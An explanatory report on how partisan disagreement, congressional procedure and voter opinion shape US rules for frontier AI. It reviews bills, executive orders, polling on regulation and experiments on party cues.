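# How party disagreement over innovation, regulation and civil liberties shapes rules for advanced AI

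## What the parties disagree about, and how disagreement blocks a law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make them. Legislators who want to regulate only these companies often set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

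As of December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI models. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of those laws gave an agency broad powers to regulate AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cites an October 2026 survey in which 66% of registered voters favoured more regulation of AI. Conflict between the parties is a likely cause of the lack of legislation, but both parties are also divided internally, and Congress can fail to pass a law that most of its members want in some form.

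### From cooperation to revocation

Between 2017 and 2022 the parties mostly worked together on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that members founded AI caucuses in the House in 2017 and the Senate in 2019, and that state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with solid bipartisan support. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which created a coordinating office and an advisory committee, and later passed laws on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. These laws were comparatively easy to agree on because they funded research and directed the government itself, and required very little of private developers. The cooperation of those years is therefore weak evidence of how the parties would have voted on binding rules. Jacobson and colleagues find that opportunities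 for cooperation narrowed after 2022, as legislators turned to stronger tools and AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over.

President Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies that the next president can cancel. His order of October 2023 directed more than 50 agencies to take over 100 actions. It also used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents certain powers over industry, to make developers of some powerful models report to the government on training and testing. Owners of very large computing facilities had to report where these were and how much computing power they had. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. In June 2026 he signed a different order, under which developers may volunteer to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before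 they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, with 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump stays in office until January 2029.

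### Oversight, money and liberty

The oldest dispute is over how much oversight AI needs. Supporters of broad federal regulation argue that it would make AI safer, reduce legal uncertainty for developers and build public trust. Opponents reply that existing laws already cover many of the risks, that new rules would slow American companies while China catches up, and that the cost would hurt small firms most. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts reject the choice between regulation and innovation and want different rules for different uses.

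Much of the disagreement is over whether to use hard governance, meaning binding rules with formal government oversight, or soft governance, meaning lighter instruments such as notice, consent and voluntary standards. Biden's reporting requirement was hard and Trump's 30-day review is soft, although both are meant to help the government learn early what a new model can do. When Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, most of the Democrats preferred hard governance and a little over half of the Republicans preferred soft.

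There is also disagreement about which level of government should write the rules. States have passed AI laws while Congress has not, and a federal law could override them, which lawyers call preemption. The federal rule can be a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington whose three speakers all wanted more oversight but disagreed about preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one standard for all 50 states, arguing that conflicting laws burden small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to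 handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Fiefia's disagreement is partly with fellow Republicans, since the Trump White House had opposed his frontier AI bill earlier in the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Both parties propose to protect households from the cost of the power plants and transmission lines that data centres need, but they differ over the means. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one Democratic bill in the House would make data centres bear the full cost, while a Senate bill from the Republican Shelley Moore Capito would have the federal energy regulator write protections for ratepayers. Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees also want to tax AI and data centres more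 heavily.

Another dispute is over who should pay when an AI system does harm. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would make developers and deployers liable. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the person who misuses a tool should be responsible, and that strict liability would discourage the experiments that produce useful systems.

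Civil liberties are freedoms that the law protects against government power, such as speech, privacy and due process. (Civil rights, by contrast, protect people from discrimination.) Both AI and the rules that govern it can threaten these freedoms. Facial recognition and similar systems make it easier to watch people, and Democrats plan to use their new majorities to investigate how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Among proposed rules, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, so companies would have to check every user's age, perhaps with an identity document or biometric data. The NO FAKES Act would make platforms liable for hosting unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, which Reason considers a threat to free speech. Both bills have sponsors from both parties. The objection to them comes from people who distrust government power whichever party holds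 it, so it doesn't show up in a count of Democrats and Republicans.

### Voters and politicians

Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation from affective polarisation. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions, and *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* describes it as a pattern in which support clusters around two distinct views. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* defines affective polarisation as the tendency of partisans to dislike, distrust and avoid people from the other party. Either can grow without the other. For example, two groups may come to like each other less even if their positions on the issues stay the same or move closer.

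A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which supporters may adopt as their own view. *The evolving study of political polarization* reviews experiments in which people often followed such cues regardless of how strong the argument was. Cues matter for a new and technical subject like frontier AI because most people have no settled opinion on it. Supporters have few cues to follow while party leaders are vague or silent, but apparent public agreement may quickly split along party lines once leaders take opposite sides.

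Division among voters also differs from division among politicians. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* notes that scholars still dispute whether ordinary Americans have moved apart on the issues or mostly stayed near the centre. In either case, a voter can tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation without choosing between licences and audits or deciding whether Washington should override California, while a senator has to vote on a text that settles those questions. Congress could therefore lack the votes for any particular bill without senators defying the 66% who want more regulation.

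### What a bill has to get past

In the House, the Speaker first sends a bill to every committee with authority over some part of it, and each committee's chair decides whether to take it up. Most bills go no further. This is an unusually heavy burden for AI bills because AI touches so many subjects. The American Leadership in AI Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu, went to seven House committees, including Agriculture and Ways and Means, according to the American Action Forum. PYMNTS, reporting on Lieu's legislation with the Republican Jay Obernolte, notes that all the committees concerned would have to consider and vote on their sections.

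A single committee for AI would be one remedy. The Democratic senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee in November 2026, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who then chaired the Commerce Committee, answered that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House were lobbying against the same idea to protect their jurisdictions. This rivalry between committees would exist even if every member belonged to one party.

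A majority party has the most control on the House floor. Uncontroversial bills pass under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. For other bills, the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority then decides. The majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four on that committee. If its members vote together, the majority party can pass a bill without any votes from the other party.

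In the Senate, a simple majority usually cannot pass a bill if the minority is determined to stop it. No rule lets a simple majority end debate on most bills, so opponents can delay a bill indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. Supporters can end a filibuster only through a vote called cloture, which usually takes 60 senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) adds that a bill often needs three-fifths of the Senate just to reach the floor. A minority can therefore block a bill because they think it is too weak as well as because they think it is too strong. In September 2026 Senate Democrats, then in the minority, blocked a Republican bill on the energy costs of data centres because they thought it did not go far enough, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing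 energy costs*.

With 56 seats, Democrats will need at least four Republicans for cloture. They could use their majority to change how the Senate applies the cloture rule, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, finds them split on whether to do so. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but a Senate rule keeps out provisions unrelated to the budget, and a safety standard for AI models would be hard to justify as a budget provision.

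Both chambers must then agree on identical wording, and the president must accept it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refused to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". Sponsors can try to avoid a veto by attaching their proposal to a bill that a president can hardly reject, such as the annual defence authorisation. Nearly half of the AI measures that had become law by May 2025 were part of defence or spending bills.

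### An invented Senate

Suppose 40 of 100 senators want strict federal rules for frontier AI, 30 want light ones and 30 want none. Seventy senators want some federal law, but if each votes only for their preferred version, strict rules get 40 votes and light rules get 30, and neither reaches the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

The 70 could still compromise. If all of them prefer a middle version to no law, it clears the 60-vote threshold with ten votes to spare. But the senators who want light rules might ask for preemption in return for their votes, so that the bill creates federal rules and removes state ones. A senator whose own state has a strong AI law may well prefer to vote the bill down and keep that law. If 10 of the 70 prefer no federal law to this one, 60 remain and the bill still passes. If 11 do, it fails by one vote, even though those 11 are fewer than one in six of the senators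 who wanted a law.

Taking preemption back out may not save the bill, because some of the 30 may have wanted a federal law mainly to get a single national standard. If 11 of them withdraw their support, the total is again 59. The House faces this choice now, as the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting its preemption clause to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

None of these senators dislikes any other, and none has a party. If most of the 40 were Democrats and most of the 60 were Republicans, the same votes would look like a party fight. Real hostility would make a law even harder to pass, because some senators would then reject a text they could live with because of who wrote it. An observer could not tell from the vote alone how much of the failure came from hostility and how much from disagreement over the contents.

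### Evidence that can tell the causes apart

Opinion surveys measure the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on one question. They can show whether voters are divided and on what, but they are a poor way to learn why, or what people would give up to get a law. Experiments are better for identifying causes. For example, a researcher can show the same proposal to two random groups, with a party's name on only one group's copy, and measure the effect of the name alone.

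Researchers who study legislators look for partisan triggers, the features of a proposal that divide lawmakers by party, such as how its sponsors define the problem. Federal and state records of bills and votes show which bills passed and who supported them, but not why, and they leave out every bill that a committee chair never took up. Court cases settle what a government may do to a company or a citizen, which limits the rules that any party could write. Election results and campaign spending are evidence of whether politicians have reason to fear voters or donors over AI, though a voter who names AI to an exit pollster may have chosen a candidate for other reasons. Comparison with other countries can test whether agreement comes more easily without a 60-vote threshold or fifty states to override, but only a few countries have passed comparable laws, and they differ from the United States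 in many other ways.

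## Opinion surveys: where voters of the two parties agree and where they part

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 found that most Democrats and most Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, and on several specific rules the partisan gap was under five points. The gap was much wider when pollsters asked about Trump, trust in the government or people's own jobs. Some of the agreement is weaker than the percentages suggest, because support drops once people hear an objection or are offered another option.

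### More regulation in principle

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. The centre asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said "too little". Another 39% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats said "about the right amount". When the centre repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little".

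Other wordings produced smaller gaps. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation in October. In a poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters that month, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more rather than let companies regulate themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). The parties were closest in a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran jointly. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

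Part of this variation probably comes from what each question asks people to judge. People who answer that the government "has done too little" are criticising the government in office, which was Republican in 2026, so a loyal Republican has some reason to call the amount about right. Fox asked about a priority, so a Republican could choose safeguards without criticising anyone.

### Specific rules, with the objections attached

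The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland explains a proposal and the arguments for and against it before asking people's opinion. In July and August 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults about a proposal for AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or cover for a medical treatment. The programs would have to pass a test by the government or an approved third party before anyone could use them. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, then chose. The Program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats were in favour. In a second national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, the figures were 78% and 82%, according to the Program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Support for a new federal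 agency to monitor AI and enforce rules was 79% among Republicans and 85% among Democrats.

In the Program for Public Consultation's survey *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 83% of Republicans found it convincing that the government should prevent harm from AI in advance, as it does with new drugs, and 65% found it convincing that the government should step in only after clear evidence of a problem. Those shares add up to 148%, so at least 48% of Republicans found both arguments convincing, although the two lead to opposite policies. Among Democrats, the minimum is 43%. People can reasonably see merit on both sides of a hard question, but many in these large majorities might change their answer if a campaign gave them only one side.

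The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger oversight, asked 1,007 likely voters about AI on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows how much the form of a question matters. Some items gave only a statement, such as that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, which 86% agreed with (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans). Others added the main objection. Support for government safety testing was 59% when the question mentioned critics' fears that it would slow development and give officials too much influence over companies.

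Republicans supported that testing more than Democrats, 65% to 56%. The question described tests that the federal government was already arranging with companies, so some Democrats may have been reacting to the administration in charge of the tests. The difference could also be due to chance, since the poll's margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies roughly 7 points for each party and 10 for the gap between them.

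The institute also asked people to choose between a temporary ban on building more powerful AI and no AI regulation at all, and 63% chose the ban, including 56% of Republicans. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. The same people answered both questions on the same day, so advocates and opponents of a ban could each cite this survey in support of their position.

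Voters divide much less by party over which level of government should write the rules than politicians' arguments would suggest. Among Annenberg's respondents in February and March, 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead, and 15% of each party wanted the states to. A third of the whole sample was not sure. When the AI Policy Institute offered a compromise that let states regulate AI until Congress passed a law, about half of each party chose it. These answers don't settle the dispute over preemption, since neither question covered what should happen to a strong state law if Congress passes a weaker one.

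### Questions that name a politician

In the same survey that found majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, would have regulated AI better as president than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans.

Many people probably answered the question about Harris from their opinion of her and Trump, which requires no knowledge of AI, so the 65-point gap does not show that voters are that far apart on AI rules. Similar gaps on other subjects support this reading. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists eight subjects on which the centre made the same comparison, and the gap was between 65 and 79 points on every one, from health care to Venezuela. AI had the smallest gap, one point below the cost of prescription drugs. It also drew the most "about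 the same" answers, 22% in each party, so some voters had not yet connected it with either politician.

The contrast also does not measure the effect of adding a name, which only an experiment could isolate. One question is about the amount of regulation and the other compares two people's performance, so they differ in more than the names.

*Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, shows a similar pattern. Safety mattered more than innovation to 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, but 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. The Republican figure is low compared with the 77% of Republicans who approved of his overall job performance. Another 42% of Republicans were not sure about his AI policy. Only 28% of Republicans believed he put safety first, compared with the 73% who wanted that priority. Most Republicans had therefore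 not adopted Trump's position by then, and many may not have known what it was.

Pollsters can also cue respondents by stating each party's position in the question. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, did this when it asked about federal preemption, telling respondents that Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI and Democrats opposed the idea. Even respondents who had never thought about the subject then knew which answer matched their party. Such results help predict how voters would react to a partisan fight, but they exaggerate how divided voters were before it.

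### Trust, and which party is in power

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI but differ on whom they trust to regulate it. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report two Pew Research Center surveys. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in a sample of 5,023 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

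Americans' trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend heavily on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. This makes it harder to draft a bill, because Democrats want more regulation than Republicans do but have less confidence in the officials who would carry it out before 2029. An independent regulator might ease the problem, and Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted experts from outside both the government and the industry to regulate AI.

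People naturally trust a government more when their own party runs it, but it is harder to establish whether their support for AI also depends on which party is in power. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) has the most detailed record. Since April 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 American adults a day from a paid survey platform and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. In December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, average support among Republicans rose above support among Democrats, and it has remained higher since.

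That timing fits the idea that partisans become keener on a powerful technology when their party controls the government. Jones presents this only as a hypothesis, and also suggests that Republicans may have liked the growing commercial use of AI and that Democrats may have disliked its association with Elon Musk. The data cover only about 330 people a month across all parties, and the sample is not fully representative of American adults.

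Pew's yearly figures go back further and give the hypothesis mixed support. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every year from 2021 to 2024, when Biden was president. The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 56% of Democrats were worried, compared with 49% of Republicans. But the share of worried Democrats had already risen under Biden, from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. Worry among Republicans rose by almost as much over those two years, in the middle of which ChatGPT came out, so something other than which party held power was raising worry in both parties.

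Since 2023, worry has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while hardly changing among moderates in both parties. We would expect this pattern if voters were following party cues, since committed partisans are the most likely to do so. But both records contain only one change of president, and much else changed that winter. A change of party control in Congress would provide a partial test. If party power matters, Democratic support for AI development should recover somewhat relative to Republican support when Democrats hold the majority. Jones plans to collect data until at least June 2027.

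### Jobs, inequality and the pace of development

The table shows questions about AI's effects on which the parties differed by at least seven points. It draws on the Annenberg and Pew surveys, an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), and the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly survey of company reputations (reported by The Washington Times, 2026).

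| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Worried about losing their job or hours to AI (people in work) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |
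| AI will harm their own career and wages | The Washington Times | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center | 75% | 68% | 7 |

Most people in both parties expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but Democrats are more likely to think their own is at risk. The surveys don't show how much of that difference is political, since Democratic voters are younger on average and Annenberg found that people aged 30 to 49 worried more about losing work than those over 50. Expectations have also changed quickly. In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to predict job losses, by 70% to 58%, and nearly all the change since then has been among Democrats.

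The 30-point gap on inequality calls for some caution because a December 2025 Fox News poll found no real difference between the parties. More than four in ten voters in each party expected AI to widen the income gap. Voters may have moved apart in the ten months between the two polls. The wording may also explain the different results, since a Republican can predict a wider income gap without considering it a "high risk".

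The parties also differ on how fast AI should develop and what the government should prioritise. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), most people in both parties considered it highly important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more to the environment. A voter from either party could therefore support a safety rule in general but oppose it once critics claimed it would help China.

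### Other countries, AI companies and bias

Fox found that about 60% of Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 60% of Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet in Maryland's 2026 survey, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Fox made people choose between cooperation and independence, whereas Maryland's researchers asked about a treaty without posing that choice. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards and warned that these might give foreign governments influence over American companies, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favour. Republicans seem to object less to international rules than to giving up American freedom of action for them.

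Opinions of the companies have become more partisan too. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also scored better among Republicans. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's small gap suggests that partisans do not simply copy the president's view of each company, since Democrats would then have rated it much higher than Republicans did. But many people may not have heard of the dispute.

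Attempts to control what AI systems say raise questions of free speech and fairness, which already divide the parties over social media. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey that asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate, from 1 to 7, how important several features were to them in choosing an AI service. On average, Americans rated accuracy 6.02, preventing harmful content 5.65, reducing bias 5.54 and promoting positive social values 4.55. Germans rated all four lower, with reducing bias at 4.75. Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and of the Greens in Germany rated every feature as more important than other respondents did.

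Party was more strongly linked to views on reducing bias in Germany than in the United States. This is surprising because content moderation has been more partisan in America. But the study compared Democrats with everyone else, including people with no party, which may understate the gap between Democrats and Republicans. It also measured what people want from a product, and someone may value an unbiased chatbot without wanting the government to require one.

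Maryland's questionnaire deals more directly with government power. Its researchers argued that many AI programs treat racial minorities, older people and women worse than others, and 77% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats found this convincing. They also argued that federal officials could use the tests to build their own political bias into AI, which convinced 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. A rule against bias in loans and hiring could therefore win support from both parties, but it could lose that support if voters came to see it as official control over opinions.

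Democrats and Republicans agree more on privacy. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security. Americans were more pessimistic about this than about any other of the 13 areas the centre covered in its two surveys. But Annenberg did not ask whether people feared companies or the state, which would matter a great deal for the kind of law they might support.

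### Sponsors, weak opinions and missing costs

Several of these surveys come from organisations with an interest in the result. According to AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, the institute teaches policymakers and the public about an "urgent need for public oversight", and a sister organisation campaigns for AI policy. The same release reports that 81% of voters in closely fought House districts preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, against 8% for no regulation. When the institute offered that choice nationally in June, it described the guardrails as a way to keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, so the low support for no regulation is unsurprising. Fox has no such stake and found a similar result, so the institute's position did not create the majority. But a sponsor can choose which alternatives to offer, as the questions about a ban show. AI Policy Institute's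 *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges this and notes that several items ran in more than one framing.

Maryland's researchers do not campaign for particular policies, but their choice of questions also favours agreement. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the 2026 series used proposals that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys. The results are good evidence that agreement on those proposals has lasted and extends to competitive states and districts, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI proposals in general would have such support. The Maryland and AI Policy Institute samples also come from online panels that people choose to join, while Pew and Annenberg recruit their panel members by random sampling.

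Many voters have unsettled opinions on AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country, where 1 would mean that people's relative positions had not changed, and 0.55 on new data centres in their own area. Opposition to these data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. AI also matters less to most voters than other subjects do. Navigator Research found growing demand for the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. A member of Congress risks little by voting against a popular AI rule if the voters who support it choose their candidate based on grocery prices.

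Even the questions that mention objections leave out most of a law's drawbacks. They refer to "red tape" or slower innovation without giving an amount, so people can't say whether they would accept a three-month delay for new models or a higher price for using them. They also cover one rule at a time, whereas a bill may include safety tests only as part of a deal that overrides state AI laws.

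## Experiments on how party labels and policy details move voters

Polls can't show why worry about AI has fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats since 2023. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans. But Republicans and Democrats also differ in age, occupation and news sources, and any of these could affect their views of AI.

Random assignment deals with this problem. Groups randomly assigned to read different versions of a text are on average alike in everything else, including traits nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the versions must have caused it.

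### Packages of rules without a party's name

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a package's chance of being chosen. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. The proposals for governing AI varied in their aim (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who developed them (governments or technology firms) and their scope (national or international). Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

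The proposal's aim mattered most. People chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a 12-point gap. This gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, these figures imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety and also preferred government to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

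Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would favour government regulation more than people on the right. They found no such difference, and ideology did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulation. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. These results suggest that the contents of AI rules do not divide people by ideology when no politician is attached to them. But the researchers combined data from seven countries, where "left" and "right" mean different things, and did not compare parties, so they could have missed a gap between American Democrats and Republicans.

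Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI before they chose but, as in the polls, they were not told what the proposals would cost. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Most legislators are more like that group than like the average voter, so they may weigh the same choice differently.

### Candidates who take a side on AI

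*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an experiment that added party labels. The Institute for Family Studies, a family policy think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 people in a national sample and in six states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, which vote Republican, and Michigan, which either party can win.

Each respondent considered one candidate for the 2026 election in their own district. The institute randomly assigned the candidate's party, Democrat or Republican, and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power generation for data centres. Respondents said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The institute subtracted the percentage who said "less likely" from the percentage who said "more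 likely".

Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties, particularly with their own party's voters. That fits the rest of the survey, in which about 80% of people wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. But support for major fines depended on the kind of harm. It was 70% when a company's AI gave instructions to a terrorist, but only 43% when an AI gave a student incorrect study help.

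The effect of supporting preemption varied across the three groups into which the institute sorted the states by Trump's share of the 2024 vote. In the 17 states where Trump did best, both Republican and Democratic voters reacted very negatively to a Republican candidate who supported preemption. Republican candidates in the other states faced no such penalty, and in the most Democratic states Republican voters favoured candidates who supported it. Perhaps Republicans in Democratic states expect preemption to remove laws that Democrats wrote, while Republicans in strongly Republican states expect it to take power from their own legislators. The experiment did not test this explanation.

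There are reasons to doubt the regional pattern. Michigan is a competitive state, yet Republican voters there were among the most hostile to candidates who supported preemption. The institute also sorted states into three groups only after noticing that Republicans in its six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, and comparisons chosen after seeing the data are more likely to reflect chance. The samples were also small. Two parties, three positions, three groups of states and two kinds of voter make 36 combinations, with an average of fewer than 200 respondents in each.

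The institute assigned the positions at random, but it measured people's own guesses about how they would vote, which are weak predictors of real votes. A question about a single issue makes that issue seem important, whereas voters in an election also consider the economy, the other candidate and their usual party. Toscano and Stone advise interpreting the answers cautiously.

The institute has publicly opposed preemption. It tried to word its questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But it chose which positions to test, and none of its candidates proposed replacing state laws with a strong federal standard, the kind of compromise that could win votes from both parties in Congress.

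### When a party's own candidates misuse AI

People may disapprove of how a party uses AI without thinking any less of the party. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) tested this in June 2024 with about 1,500 Democrats, 1,500 Republicans and 1,500 independents. A random third of each group read that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters, a third read the same about Republican candidates, and a third read nothing. The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which prevented them from choosing comparisons afterwards.

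Partisans who read about their own party were more likely to see a violation of campaign norms, but they did not rate the party any lower, and neither did opponents or independents. Tests designed to rule out a substantial effect also showed no substantial change in any group. However, opinions of a whole party are hard to change with one short text, so ratings of a named candidate caught using a deepfake might fall more.

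The information did change opinions about AI. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, also in June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues asked whether the development and use of powerful AI systems should be paused immediately. Of those who had read about deceptive campaigning, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. With about 500 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 percentage points.

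In the experiment with partisans, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats who had read nothing supported a halt. Republicans were also more worried than Democrats in Pew's surveys that year. Reading about deception significantly increased support among Democrats, and the candidates' party made no clear difference. A scandal in either party could therefore increase demand for strict rules while doing little harm to the party responsible. Jungherr and colleagues caution that such demand may not produce a law, and give gun control as an example of strong public concern without legislation.

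Information can also reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Both sides of a debate over AI rules could therefore use information to move voters without mentioning a party.

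### The missing test of endorsements

None of these experiments measured how a party's endorsement affects support for an AI rule. The Institute for Family Studies tested the reverse, how a position on AI affects support for a candidate. No experiment with published results appears to have run the central test of whether party cues would divide voters over AI rules, which is to compare support for a rule with and without the endorsement of a party or its leader.

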